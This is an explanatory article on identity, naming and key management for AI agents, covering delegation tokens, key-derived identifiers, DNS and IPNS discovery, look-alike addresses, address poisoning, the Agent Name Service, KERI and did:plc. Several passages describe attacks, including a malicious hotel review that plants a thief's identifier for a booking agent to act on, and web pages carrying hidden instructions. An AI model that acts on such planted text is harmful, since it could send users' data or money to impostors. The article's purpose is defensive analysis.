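The hotel can use an identifier to check which agent is calling, but not whether anyone authorised the call. Authorisation is harder to check when agents pass work to sub-agents. Prakash cites a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which authenticated its callers. His Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds a record of each delegation to a token. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) and *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) describe different designs under the same name.

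The user's system signs the first block of the token, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may delegate the task. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block that names the next agent, gives a reason and narrows the permissions. In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent starts with every tool and $5. It lets a research agent search, browse and spend up to 50 cents, which in turn lets a temporary sub-agent search and spend up to 10 cents. The sub-agent adds a last block with a hash of its result and a cost of 3 cents. The signature on that block shows that the sub-agent made these claims, but they could be false.

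Prakash timed the checks on an Apple M3 Max. A token for a single step takes 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. The first delegation in a chain adds about 400 bytes, and each later one adds 340 to 380. A chain with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than 0.75 milliseconds to verify. In ten runs using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of a total of about 2.75 seconds. Signatures are clearly fast and small enough for agents to use on every request. But the tests ran on one machine, so they leave out the time it takes to fetch keys from distant servers.

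Prakash also ran 600 attacks, and AIP rejected all of them. These were six types of attack with 100 attempts at each:

- using a tool outside the permissions
- delegating more times than allowed
- presenting an expired token
- presenting a token that someone signed with the wrong key
- leaving the reason for a delegation blank
- altering a token

Ordinary signed web tokens stopped four of the six types. They missed the excess delegations and the blank reasons because they have no delegation limit and no field for a reason.

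The 600 attempts are closer to six tests than to 600, because a verifier applies the same rules every time and repeating an attack 100 times adds little. Prakash also chose attacks that the protocol's rules already covered. The result shows that the software follows those rules in the cases he tried, but not how often a determined attacker would fail.

In August, Prakash (2026) published a revised specification, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, which describes a weakness the earlier version had missed. Anyone who copies a valid token can use it until it expires, because verification does not check whether the presenter is the agent the token was meant for. None of the six attacks involved a stolen token that was still valid. Prakash now forbids implementers from describing verification as authenticating the presenter, and leaves that authentication to other protocols.

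The revision also corrects the March paper, which treated the narrowing of permissions as something the signatures enforced. A chain of signatures shows that nobody forged or reordered the blocks, but an agent can still sign a block that grants more permissions than the agent has. The verifier has to compare the permissions at each step separately. Prakash also replaced the budget rule, which could not express the comparison he intended and either rejected valid chains or could let any budget through. In the March tests, the software had rejected every attempt to raise the budget.

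The handshake that Duda and colleagues designed protects better against stolen permits, since the agent named in the capability has to sign the request. An AIP verifier could get the same protection for a sub-agent with an aip:key identifier by reading the key from the last delegation block and sending the sub-agent a challenge.

### Keys for minutes, domain names for years

AIP has two kinds of identifier. Prakash recommends `aip:key` for sub-agents that an agent creates for a single task and whose permission lasts about five minutes. Long-lived agents get names such as `aip:web:example.com/agents/research-analyst`, which point to a page on the operator's website that lists the agent's current keys. In Tor, by contrast, a key-based address stays the same for years.

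Prakash's reason is that an aip:key identifier works only with its original key. If the key leaks, the agent needs a new identifier, which hardly matters for a sub-agent that runs for five minutes. A website can list a new key under the old name, and Prakash suggests doing so every 90 days. The W3C CCG likewise strongly discourages using a did:key for interactions that last weeks or months, because the owner of a stolen key can neither replace it nor deactivate the identifier. It makes an exception where there is high confidence that hardware protects the private key.

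Key theft is a greater danger for agents than for hidden services. Version 3 of the .onion scheme lets an operator keep the long-term private key offline and give the server temporary ones. In the handshake with SIDs, the agent uses the key behind its identifier to sign at the start of every session, so the running software needs access to that key. An agent that reads hotel reviews and web pages, any of which may contain hidden instructions, is a risky place to keep a key that cannot be replaced.

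Domain names have a different drawback. If Maria's agent is `aip:web:tern-travel.com/agents/maria`, its name lasts only as long as Tern renews the domain and keeps the page up. If Maria takes her agent to a competitor, Tern keeps the name and any reputation the agent has built under it. She could keep an identifier made from the agent's key if she or the agent had the private key. The developers of x0x accept the risk and call an agent's key pair its permanent identity.

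### Moving to another cloud company

A key-based identifier lets others recognise an agent after it changes host. Suppose Maria's instance has made eleven bookings with the hotel chain, which records them under the instance's SID and has stopped asking for a deposit. Tern then moves its agents from one cloud company to another. The instance gets a new machine and a new network address, so a hotel that identified it by its address would no longer recognise it.

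To move an agent to a new machine, Tern stops the instance, copies its memory and private key over an encrypted connection, and deletes the originals. x0x allows a similar move because it keeps the agent's key in a file that the owner can import on different hardware. ant-quic's developers also describe a network address as a changeable hint about where to find someone, not as an identity.

When the instance next contacts the hotel chain, it sends its SID and public key. The hotel's server hashes the key, confirms that it gives the SID, and finds the eleven bookings. This doesn't prove that the caller is the instance, because anyone who has dealt with the instance could know its SID and public key, so the server sends a fresh challenge for the caller to sign. With the toy RSA key from earlier, the correct signature on a challenge of 9 is 15, which the server can check with the public key.

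In practice, the instance should sign the hotel's identifier together with the challenge. Otherwise a dishonest website that the instance visits could present the hotel's challenge as its own and use the instance's answer to log in at the hotel as Maria's agent. The first message of the SID handshake guards against this because its signature covers the hotel agent's SID.

Neither the cloud company nor Tern takes part in the calculation. The hotel chain doesn't need to ask them or consult a store, because it saved the SID when it first dealt with the instance. It can now apply the old record and waive the deposit.

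The check shows only that the key is the same. *SoulAuth* surveys other designs for agents that outlast their hosts. One of these, by Zhao and Zhao, requires an agent's identity, memory and software to persist but allows the model and the server to be replaced. Of the parts that must persist, the hotel's challenge covers only identity. The new copy would still give the right answer if Tern had lost the instance's memory during the move, and the old copy would also give it if Tern had forgotten to shut that copy down.

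x0x offers a partial safeguard against copies. Each machine has a key pair separate from the agent's, and a contact can pin an agent to one machine and reject it anywhere else. A hotel that did this would catch a thief who had copied the agent's key but not the machine's. It would also turn away Maria's instance after an honest move, until someone at the hotel changed the setting.

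## Finding an agent and recognising its name

The hotel chain could recognise Maria's instance after its move because it had saved the instance's SID. On first contact, neither side has a saved SID for the other. Suppose the chain is called Lupa Hotels and Maria's instance has never booked with it. A thief generates a key pair and writes a travel blog post that presents the resulting SID as that of Lupa's booking agent. Maria's instance finds the post and contacts the thief's agent. The agent's public key hashes to the SID and the agent answers a fresh challenge correctly, so the instance sends it Maria's passport details.

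Every check passed because the checks only compare a key with an identifier. No calculation on the key can show whether the identifier belongs to Lupa Hotels, because that is a fact about the company. The instance has to get the identifier from a source it has some reason to trust.

An unknown caller is less of a problem for the hotel, which can open an empty record under the new SID and ask for a deposit. The hotel runs the same risk as Maria only if the caller claims to be an agent it has heard about from someone else.

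Tor users have long faced the first-contact problem, because nobody can find a new onion service until its owner advertises the address. In *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?*, Winter, Dutkowska-Żuk and colleagues (2018) surveyed 517 Tor users. About 48% found addresses through social networks such as Reddit, 46% through search engines, 46% through links they came across while browsing, and only 18% through word of mouth. Some complained that public lists of links contained many dead addresses and the occasional phishing site.

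Duda and colleagues propose finding agents through brokers, which would index agents by what they can do. Maria's instance would ask a broker for a hotel-booking agent in Rome and receive an SID. A dishonest or hacked broker could send back the thief's SID, so the instance should trace the SID it receives to a place where Lupa itself published it. Duda and colleagues describe two such places.

### Publishing under a domain name

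The domain name system (DNS) is a worldwide directory that links each domain name to data its owner chooses, such as the address of a web server. To publish its agents there, Lupa would add two kinds of text record to its domain:

```
_agents.lupahotels.example   the SIDs of all Lupa's agents
<SID>.lupahotels.example     one agent's public key, name,
                             description and protocol
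```

Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so an attacker on the network can forge them. DNSSEC, an extension to DNS, adds a chain of signatures. The operators of the DNS root vouch for the key of .example, the operators of .example vouch for Lupa's key, and Lupa signs its records with that key. Software that already has the root's public key can check the whole chain.

Lupa can still alter the records, and so can the company that hosts its DNS if it holds the signing key, or anyone who steals that key. The registry that runs .example could vouch for a different key and send visitors to other servers. None of them can put a false key under an existing SID, because it would fail the hash check. But they can all change the list at `_agents`, and if a newcomer reads a false SID there, its key will pass the hash check.

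Withholding an entry takes less power than forging one. Attackers can flood Lupa's name servers with traffic, and an internet provider can refuse to pass on the answers. Lupa can remove an agent by deleting its records, and the registry can remove all of Lupa's agents by suspending the domain. If Lupa forgets to renew the domain, whoever registers it next can publish a new list.

### Publishing under a key

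IPNS needs no domain. It works with IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network that names each document by a hash of its contents. Any edit gives the document a new name, so IPNS adds a fixed name, computed from a public key, and a signed record that points from this name to the latest version:

```
name:       /ipns/...  (computed from the agent's public key)
value:      /ipfs/...  (hash of the current document)
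sequence:   42
expiry:     a date
signature:  made with the agent's private key
```

A distributed hash table stores these records across many computers, each of which keeps the entries whose names fall nearest to its own position.

Only the holder of the private key can alter an entry, for example by signing record 43 to replace record 42. The computers that store the record can't forge one, but they can withhold it. In an eclipse attack, which Duda and colleagues list as a danger, an attacker surrounds a target with his own machines so that they receive all its queries. These machines could return nothing, or they could keep returning record 42 after the agent has published 43, and the reader couldn't tell until 42 expired. Tor makes this attack harder by moving each service's descriptor to an unpredictable place every day, whereas an IPNS name always maps to the same place in the table.

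IPNS has no registry that a court could order to remove an entry. But an entry's record expires unless the owner signs a new one, and the document it points to remains available only while some computer stores it.

The table also has no index, so Maria's instance can't find the document by searching for "hotels in Rome" or even "Lupa". Somebody must first give it the name computed from the key. Duda and colleagues therefore suggest joining the two systems. Lupa would list the IPNS name in its DNS records, and a newcomer would follow it to the document. The registry could still break or redirect the link from the domain, but anyone who had already saved the IPNS name would no longer need that link.

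### Zooko's triangle

The trouble with all of these names fits a conjecture that the developer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn put forward in 2001, now known as Zooko's triangle. A naming system might have three desirable properties:

- readable: people can remember the name and recognise it
- secure: the name leads to one holder, and an impostor can't make it lead elsewhere
- decentralised: no authority hands out names

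Wilcox-O'Hearn proposed that a naming system can have any two of three properties, but not all three: names that people can read, security against impersonation, and independence from a central authority. The domain lupahotels.example is readable and fairly secure, but a registry controls it. An SID is secure and needs no authority, but people can't remember it. The label "Lupa Hotels Booking" is readable and needs no authority, but an impostor can use it too.

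One option is to drop the requirement that a name mean the same thing to everyone. A petname is a private label, like "Mum" in a phone's contact list. Maria's software could store Lupa's SID under "hotel in Rome" and show her only the label. An impostor can call itself anything, but it can't appear under a label that Maria gave to another key. Petnames work well from the second contact onwards, but they don't help with the first. Lupa also can't advertise using Maria's petname, because only her software links it to Lupa's SID.

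Blockchain naming systems aim for all three properties at once. Many computers jointly keep a ledger of names, and a fixed rule gives each name to whoever claims it first. The rule doesn't consider who ought to have the name, so a squatter who registers "lupahotels" before Lupa does will hold it securely. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that these systems also have problems with misspelt look-alikes, hijacking of expired names and clashes between rival systems, and cites research that found over 26,000 misspelt names registered on them.

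A third approach adds a layer of readable names on top of the keys. Winter and colleagues mention two such systems for Tor. The Onion Name System gives a service a readable name that is unique worldwide. In the GNU Name System, users keep their own lists of names for keys and can consult one another's lists. In both, software turns the readable name into a key-based one and then checks the key as usual. The naming layer can therefore send a visitor to the wrong service only during the lookup, and the visitor can save the result to avoid repeating it.

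### The cost of a look-alike

An impostor can imitate the beginning of someone else's address by generating keys in bulk until one matches, which is how Facebook got its readable address.

A random key has a 1 in 32^8 chance of matching eight chosen base32 characters. If a desktop computer tests 10 million keys a second, the search works out as follows:

```
expected tries = 32^8 = 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion
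time           = 1.1 trillion / 10 million per second
               ≈ 110,000 seconds ≈ 31 hours
```

Winter and colleagues put the average at half this many tries. That would be right if the attacker tried each possible beginning only once, but random keys repeat beginnings.

Every further character multiplies the work by 32, so the same computer would need about 41 days to match nine characters and about 3,700 years to match twelve. As with whole addresses, the work shrinks when there are many targets. Imitating any one of a million agents to eight characters takes 1.1 million tries, or about a tenth of a second.

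Some characters in an identifier are the same or nearly the same for every key, so an attacker needs little or no searching to match them. The sample SIDs all start with "1", so an attacker who wants to match the first eight characters only has to search for seven, which takes under an hour. Every did:key identifier for an ed25519 key begins with `did:key:z6Mk`, so a screen that showed only those 12 characters would show the same text for every such agent. A version 3 .onion address can only end in "ad", "id", "qd" or "yd".

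Tor's developers worried about look-alike addresses in 2017 while settling the version 3 format. In January one of them, teor, defended putting the key first so that people could tell addresses apart. In March he reported on the Tor Project mailing list that the people behind a large onion site wanted the checksum first instead, because people ignore a checksum at the end. With the checksum first, a look-alike key's different checksum would change the opening characters unpredictably.

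Tor kept the key first, and putting the checksum first would have done little against a determined attacker. The first eight characters hold 40 bits in either order, so matching them would still take about 2^40 keys. With the checksum first, 16 of those bits would come from the checksum and 24 from the key. The attacker could discard nearly all the keys by checking the 24 key bits, and would have to compute a checksum for only about 65,000.

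### How people check addresses

Someone on the mailing list replied that readable beginnings might do more harm than good by training people to look only at the beginning, but knew of no research on the question. Winter and colleagues collected some data later that year. They recruited people for a survey through the Tor Project's blog, Twitter and Reddit, received 828 responses, and kept the 517 from people who finished it and passed at least two of four attention checks. They also interviewed 17 people.

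Of the 517 respondents, 79% wanted to verify that an onion service was authentic. The most common method was copying the address from a trusted source (64%), followed by using bookmarks (52%) and checking the address bar (45%). Addresses then had 16 characters. When asked how many they checked, 20% of respondents said up to nine, 5% said nine to twelve and 19% said thirteen or more. The rest, about half, gave no answer. So nearly half of those who answered checked no more characters than an attacker could match in a few weeks on one computer. Of all respondents, 29% said they sometimes could not tell a real service from an impersonation.

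Most of these people rated their knowledge of privacy and security as high or expert, so the average user probably checks less. *Dizzy* (2022), a study that crawled onion services, records that Tor Browser dropped the older 16-character addresses in October 2021. People seem unlikely to check a larger share of the 56-character ones.

Winter and colleagues also looked for look-alikes among .onion addresses that had leaked to the DNS root servers, which can happen when somebody types one into an ordinary browser. Three days of leaked requests in September 2017 contained 15,471 well-formed addresses, or about 120 million pairs, of which 8,672 were extremely similar on a measure that gives extra weight to the beginning. The addresses bitfog2jzic5tnh7 and bitfog2y7y2pfv75, for example, share their first seven characters. Chance would produce a seven-character match in fewer than 1 in 200 samples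 of this size, so somebody almost certainly searched for the match. That person could have been a phisher, or an owner who had generated several addresses with the same beginning. Other pairs differed in a single character near the end, which suggests typing errors.

### Address poisoning

The survey recorded what people say they check. Cryptocurrency gives better evidence of what happens when they don't, because every transfer is public. An Ethereum address is part of a hash of a public key, much like an SID, and consists of 40 hexadecimal digits. Wallet apps often show only the beginning and end, which is the weakness that *There Will Be Spam* (2026) identifies behind a scam called address poisoning. The scam has four steps:

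1. Watch the public ledger until a victim pays somebody.
2. Generate a key pair whose address begins and ends like the payee's.
3. Put the look-alike into the victim's payment history. The attacker can send the victim a few cents, or use a flaw in common token software that lets anyone record a payment of zero in the victim's name.
4. Wait for the victim to copy the wrong address from the history.

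Tsuchiya and colleagues searched transfers on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain from July 2022 to June 2024. They flagged cases where somebody paid one address and then, usually within 20 minutes, a suspicious transfer appeared involving a look-alike address, one with at least the same first three and last four digits. They found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. In 6,633 cases the victim sent money to the look-alike, losing at least $83.8 million in total. The true losses are higher, because the search covered only a few currencies pegged to the dollar and left out one theft of about $68 million. On a separate set of known cases, their detector caught 97.2% of the look-alikes and raised no false alarms.

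Only about one attempt in 41,000 succeeded, but each attempt cost about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on the other chain. The look-alike addresses were also cheap to generate. Most of the large groups matched at most 14 digits, which Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate would take an ordinary server less than two days and cost about $43. One group matched 20 digits, or 80 bits, the length of a whole version 2 .onion address. That group had about a million targets to choose from, which made its search about a million times shorter. The search cost an estimated $1.7 million at most, and the group made a profit of about $4 million.

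In tests, one graphics card generated 516 million Ethereum addresses a second. At that speed, the search for eight base32 characters would take 35 minutes instead of 31 hours, but ed25519 keys need different arithmetic, so the rate would differ.

Across the whole sample, a closer resemblance did not reliably make attacks more successful. It mattered more when several look-alikes competed for the same victim, which happened in 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum. In those cases, the most similar address or the earliest one tended to succeed. This suggests that many victims chose a familiar-looking address from a list they trusted, without comparing addresses.

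### Does software escape the problem?

A program can compare all 33 characters of an SID as easily as eight, and no attacker can feasibly generate a key that matches them all. Look-alike SIDs are therefore no threat when Lupa's server looks up a caller's SID in its own database.

Maria's instance is more exposed, because it may take an address from text that a stranger wrote. A hotel review could say "Lupa's booking agent has moved to a new SID", followed by the thief's SID. The instance would then compare every character correctly, but against the thief's SID instead of Lupa's. The thief would need a look-alike only if Maria was going to glance at the address before approving the payment.

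An agent's own records can be just as unsafe. Victims of address poisoning copied addresses from their own payment histories, to which strangers could add entries. An agent that logs every message it receives and later searches the log for "Lupa" has the same weakness. A language model may also treat two long strings as identical without comparing them exactly, since it processes an address like any other text.

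Petnames offer a practical defence. Tern could keep an address book outside the model and build its payment tool to accept only labels from that book, not raw addresses. A malicious review could then at worst persuade the instance to pay the wrong one of Maria's existing contacts. Tsuchiya and colleagues similarly recommend that people keep a list of trusted addresses. But someone still has to enter the right address in the book the first time.

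### The Agent Name Service

Maria is far more likely to know Lupa's domain, which appears on its receipts and advertisements, than its SID. The Agent Name Service starts from domains for that reason. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a universal directory of agents backed by certificates, and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, redesigned it. Lupa's booking agent might be called:

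```
ans://v1.0.0.booking.lupahotels.example
```

The name contains a version number and a domain. To register it, Lupa and a company called a registration authority go through these steps:

1. Lupa submits the domain, the version, the agent's web address and a request for an identity certificate, which contains the agent's public key.
2. The authority checks that Lupa controls the domain, by asking it to place a given value in its DNS records or on its website.
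3. The authority obtains two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and the other ties the agent's key to the full name with its version number.
4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log, a public list that can grow but that nobody can edit unnoticed.
5. Lupa installs the certificates and adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

The log's operator hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, and signs this top hash. Changing any old entry would change the top hash. To prove that the log contains Lupa's entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and Maria's instance uses them to recompute the top hash. A log of a million entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

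Maria's instance can choose how much to check. At Bronze, the lowest tier, it checks only the web certificate. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in Lupa's DNS records, which works only if Lupa uses DNSSEC. At Gold, it also checks the log.

ANS therefore uses key pairs and proof of possession, just as SIDs do. But Maria's instance has to trust the registration authority that a name and a key belong together, instead of verifying this by computation. In return, it gets a name that Maria can read. More parties can also take the name away. The authority can revoke it, and must do so if the domain passes to somebody else. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an authority and a log operator could collude to forge entries. Their main remedy is to copy the log's top hash regularly to a public ledger that neither party controls.

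Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid web certificate for it, and the payment agent can't tell it from the supplier's domain. ANS only partly solves this. The minimum registration requires only control of a domain, so the owner of lupa-hotels.example, with a hyphen, could register an agent and pass all three tiers. The payment agent would be safe if it already knew the right domain, or if it required the optional evidence of which organisation is behind the name. Look-alike domains do cost more than look-alike keys because each one requires a fee, and each also leaves a public record.

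An ANS name also identifies one version of the software at one domain, not an agent instance. Tern's instances would all share a name unless Tern gave each its own subdomain and registered it. The design calls for an authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, but a busy operator could start that many instances in minutes.

A related project, DNS-AID, publishes where to reach an agent and what it can do. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) notes that DNS-AID requires DNSSEC, whereas an ANS authority only warns an operator whose domain lacks it. It also notes that ANS spreads its information across several DNS records and other files, which a visiting agent has to collect. Courtney and colleagues expect operators to use both, with DNS-AID for finding an agent and ANS for deciding whether to trust it.

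The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched DNS-AID in May 2026 with members including Cloudflare and GoDaddy. ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November, with eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification. The Agent Directory Service, another foundation project, can already verify ANS identities. The foundation called the specification "formalized" in its announcement, but Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the project's home page, still describes the documents as drafts under active development.

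## Keeping an identifier when its key changes

Maria's instance kept its SID when it moved to a new server because its private key moved with it. If Tern gives the instance a new key pair, the new public key hashes to a different SID. Lupa Hotels finds no bookings under that SID, so it asks for a deposit, as it would with a stranger.

The *KERI specification* (2026) from Trust over IP, an industry group that writes digital identity standards, calls an identifier ephemeral if its key can't be replaced. The owner has to abandon such an identifier once the private key weakens or leaks. A .onion address has the same limit. Its operator can keep the long-term key offline but can't replace it without changing the address.

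### Planned replacement, loss and theft

Suppose Tern replaces the instance's key as a routine precaution. Tern still has the old private key, so it can sign a notice that SID A is now SID B. Lupa checks the signature and moves the eleven bookings to the new SID. However, the notice has to reach everyone who saved SID A. The old key also still produces valid signatures, so somebody who finds it in a backup next year can sign a second notice saying that SID A is now SID C. A hotel that missed the first notice can't tell which came first, because a signer can write any date.

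If a disk failure destroys the only copy of the key, nobody can sign a notice. Tern could phone Lupa and explain, but an impostor could tell the same story. Tern can't retire the SID either, because that also requires a signature. A careful owner would sign a retirement notice on the first day and store it separately from the key.

After a theft, both the owner and the thief hold the key, so the thief can sign anything the owner can. He can answer Lupa's challenges, accept jobs and name a successor SID of his own. If Tern announces that signatures made after Tuesday are false, the thief can backdate his to Monday. He can also sign a revocation at any time, which would put the instance out of business.

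Permanently retiring an identifier still works after its key is stolen. If services treat every validly signed retirement notice as final, it hardly matters who signed it, because a thief could use one only to cause disruption. But the instance loses its record along with its identifier. For the instance to keep both, services need a reason to prefer the owner's new key to the thief's, and a signature from the stolen key can't provide one. Duda and colleagues recommend that implementations support key rotation and revocation, but don't give a procedure for replacing the key behind an SID.

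### Committing to the next key in advance

KERI, short for Key Event Receipt Infrastructure, relies on a second key that the thief is unlikely to have. Its main technique is pre-rotation, in which the owner commits to the next key before needing it. For Maria's instance it would work like this:

1. Tern generates two key pairs, key 0 and key 1. It gives key 0 to the instance and locks key 1 away without publishing even the public half.
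2. Tern writes a first record, the inception event, containing public key 0 and a hash of public key 1, and signs it with private key 0. A hash of this record becomes the instance's identifier.
3. When key 0 needs replacing, Tern takes key 1 out of storage and generates key 2. It writes a rotation event that reveals public key 1 and contains a hash of public key 2, and signs it with private key 1.
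4. The instance now signs with key 1, and key 2 stays in storage until the next rotation.

Each event also contains a hash of the one before, so the log forms a chain:

```
identifier = hash(event 0)

event 0:  key 0, hash(key 1)                  signed with key 0
event 1:  key 1, hash(key 2), hash(event 0)   signed with key 1
event 2:  key 2, hash(key 3), hash(event 1)   signed with key 2
```

Lupa hashes event 0 and compares the result with the identifier it saved. It then hashes key 1, compares that with the commitment in event 0, checks the signature, and repeats these checks through the end of the log. The last event contains the key that should be used to answer today's challenge. The eleven bookings are still under the same identifier.

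A thief who copies key 0 can't write event 1, because he would need the private half of a key that he knows only by its hash. Once Tern publishes event 1, key 0 stops being valid for new signatures.

In the simplest arrangement, the key that authorises a rotation becomes the everyday signing key. KERI also allows an owner to separate the two roles, so Maria could hold the rotation keys while Tern holds the signing keys. To move her agent to a competitor, she would publish a rotation event that reveals her own key, gives it no signing power, and names the competitor's key as the new signing key. She and the competitor would both sign the event. The agent could then leave with its identifier and record without Tern's consent.

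### What a thief can still do

Even with pre-rotation, a thief can use key 0 until somebody notices. He can book rooms as Maria's instance, and his signatures will pass Lupa's checks. A KERI log can also contain entries between rotations, such as hashes of documents the owner endorses, and the thief can add these too. Tern can later publish a rotation event that displaces the thief's entries since the last rotation, and newcomers will then follow the repaired log. Under KERI's rules, however, Tern remains responsible for harm done with the stolen key, though the protocol doesn't settle who pays for the rooms.

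Theft of key 1 is much worse. The thief can publish a rotation event before Tern does and commit to a next key of his own. An ordinary rotation can't displace another rotation, so he keeps the identifier for good. Trust over IP acknowledges that the only protection from this attack is the difficulty of stealing the next key before its first use. If Tern stores both keys on the server where the instance runs, a thief needs to copy only one disk. An agent that generates and stores all its own keys has this weakness, because anyone who takes over the agent also gets the next key.

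An instance that loses key 1 keeps working but can't rotate its keys. To prevent this, KERI lets an owner commit to several next keys and give each a weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a rotation needs signatures whose weights add up to at least 1. Any two of the 1/2 keys are enough, as is one of them with both 1/4 keys. If the keys are stored separately, the owner can still rotate after losing one, and a thief who steals only one can't.

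An operator can add another safeguard by delegating the instance's identifier. Tern would have to approve each of the instance's rotations by recording a hash of it in Tern's own log, so a thief would need to compromise both Tern and the instance. Tern and the instance could also reverse a thief's rotation, as long as the thief had not obtained approval for a second one. But the inception event would name Tern as the delegator, so Maria couldn't take that identifier to a competitor without Tern's cooperation.

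### Two versions of one history

Once Lupa has a copy of a log, the hash chain prevents anyone from altering it unnoticed, but it doesn't stop an owner from writing two logs. Tern could sign one version of event 1 that commits to key 2 and another that commits to a different key. It could show Lupa the first version, sign a contract with key 2, and later produce the second, in which key 2 never belonged to the instance.

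KERI's first defence is a set of witnesses, servers that the owner names in the log. Each witness signs a receipt for the first valid version of an event that it receives and rejects later versions, apart from permitted recoveries. Suppose Tern names four witnesses and an event needs three receipts. Two conflicting versions would need six receipts in total. If one witness is dishonest, it might sign both versions, but the three honest witnesses would sign only one each. That makes at most five receipts, so at most one version can get enough. An event can also get its three receipts if one witness is offline.

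This arithmetic fails if two of the four are dishonest, and the owner chooses all four. KERI therefore also has watchers, which work for the party relying on the log. A watcher keeps the first version it sees of every event and compares it with other watchers' versions. Two properly signed and witnessed versions of an ordinary rotation prove that something is wrong, and Lupa should then stop trusting the identifier. They don't show whether Tern cheated or somebody stole its keys.

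Watchers also protect against keys stolen long after Tern stopped using them. A thief with an old key might be able to write an alternative version of an old event, but any watcher with the original would reject it. An attacker could still deceive Lupa if Lupa has never seen the log and the attacker controls every source it consults. Trust over IP hopes that a global network of watchers will develop, and instructs verifiers to trust a log when they find no conflicting version. That rule is reasonable for an identifier that many parties watch, but verifiers may find no conflict for a new agent only because nobody was watching its log.

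Lupa has to fetch and check a whole log, whereas an SID would only require hashing one key. The extra work makes little sense for a sub-agent that runs for five minutes, and KERI also supports identifiers without a rotation log. KERI's witnesses have to use this type. If a witness's key leaks, the owner replaces the witness in the next rotation event.

### Bluesky's identifiers

The social network Bluesky uses a simpler arrangement called did:plc, which has run at a far larger scale than any of the agent schemes. PLC Directory reported over twelve million identifiers by October 2024. Its *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) gives the current rules.

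As in KERI, the identifier comes from a first record and not directly from a key. The owner lists between one and five rotation keys in that record, along with separate keys for everyday signing, and signs it with one of the rotation keys. Software hashes the signed record with SHA-256, writes the result in base32 and keeps the first 24 characters:

```
did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz
```

Anyone can repeat this calculation. longform.social's *Risks of DID:PLC* includes a worked example for a real account, in which the first 24 characters of the 52-character hash match the identifier. Each later update can change any of the keys and contains a hash of the update before it.

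Any rotation key can authorise an update, but a key higher in the list can override that update within 72 hours. Suppose Maria's key comes first in the list and Tern's second. On Monday at 9:00, a thief with Tern's key signs an update that removes Maria's key and adds his own. Maria has 72 hours to sign a replacement that branches off from the last good update. The directory accepts it because her key ranks above the one that signed the thief's update. If she doesn't sign one, the thief's update becomes permanent at 9:00 on Thursday. The same window applies to a tombstone, the update that deactivates an identifier for good, so Maria could also reverse a tombstone signed with Tern's key.

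If the thief has Maria's key instead, Tern can't undo anything, because its key ranks lower. The top key therefore needs the same protection as KERI's next key. If a rotation key is lost, any remaining one can authorise a replacement. But an owner with only one rotation key gets no benefit from the ranking or the window. Most Bluesky users leave recovery to their hosting provider, and AT Protocol's *account recovery*, a guide for the network that Bluesky belongs to, recommends a self-held key mainly to people who want independence and can manage keys safely.

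If a key change comes from a lower-ranked key, Lupa can't be sure for 72 hours that the change will stand. An agent can do a lot in that time, so Lupa could keep accepting ordinary bookings but hold back large refunds or changes to payment details.

All updates go through one central directory, which can't forge them because it has none of the private keys. But it can refuse valid updates, withhold information or serve the wrong branch when two conflict, as PLC Directory acknowledges. It also supplies the timestamps that determine whether Maria's recovery was in time, so a dishonest directory could refuse her update until Thursday afternoon and then reject it as late. KERI doesn't need a single directory, but its users have to arrange their own witnesses and watchers.

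The 24 characters hold 120 bits of the hash. An owner would have to try about 2^60 first records to find two with the same identifier, compared with about 2^80 keys to find two with the same SID. Each attempt needs a new signature, and the directory would register only one of the two records, so a collision would be hard to exploit. A scheme without a directory should keep more of the hash.

### Can an expiry date allow a new key?

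Duda and colleagues propose that an agent could use an IPNS name as its identifier. They claim in their draft that the expiry date on an IPNS record "enables key rotation or identity revocation".

Suppose the private key behind the instance's IPNS name is S, and record 42 expires on 1 July. Tern waits until then and publishes record 43, signed with a new key. A reader rejects the record because the new public key doesn't match the name, which Tern computed from the old one. Tern has to sign record 43 with S, whether or not record 42 has expired.

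The claim is true of a different key, a separate one for everyday signing that Tern can list in the document the record points to. Tern can replace that key by publishing a new document and signing a new record with S. Readers eventually stop relying on the old document because its record expires. But S remains the controlling key permanently, and Tern has to use it every time a record runs out, whereas a KERI owner needs the stored key only for a rotation.

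Expiry can also retire an identifier if the owner stops renewing the record. This works if S is lost, because nobody can renew the record, but a thief who has S can keep renewing it. The thief can also give the record the highest sequence number the format allows, which leaves the owner no higher number to use.

### RSA-260 and ageing keys

Keys also become unsafe because attacks improve. An attacker breaks an RSA key by factoring a large number, and version 2 .onion addresses came from 1024-bit RSA keys.

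On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026).

Cook estimated in *New RSA number factored* that breaking an 862-bit RSA key is about as hard as breaking symmetric encryption with a 74-bit key. A standard formula for the work needed to factor a number gives the same figure, and gives 80 bits for 1024-bit RSA. By that formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about 80 times as much work as factoring the 862-bit RSA-260, which is a small margin for a key that has to protect an identifier for years.

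An attacker who factored a version 2 service's key would have the service's own private key, and would not have to search for another key with the same 80-bit hash. Progress in factoring doesn't have the same effect on ed25519, because factoring methods don't work on elliptic curves.

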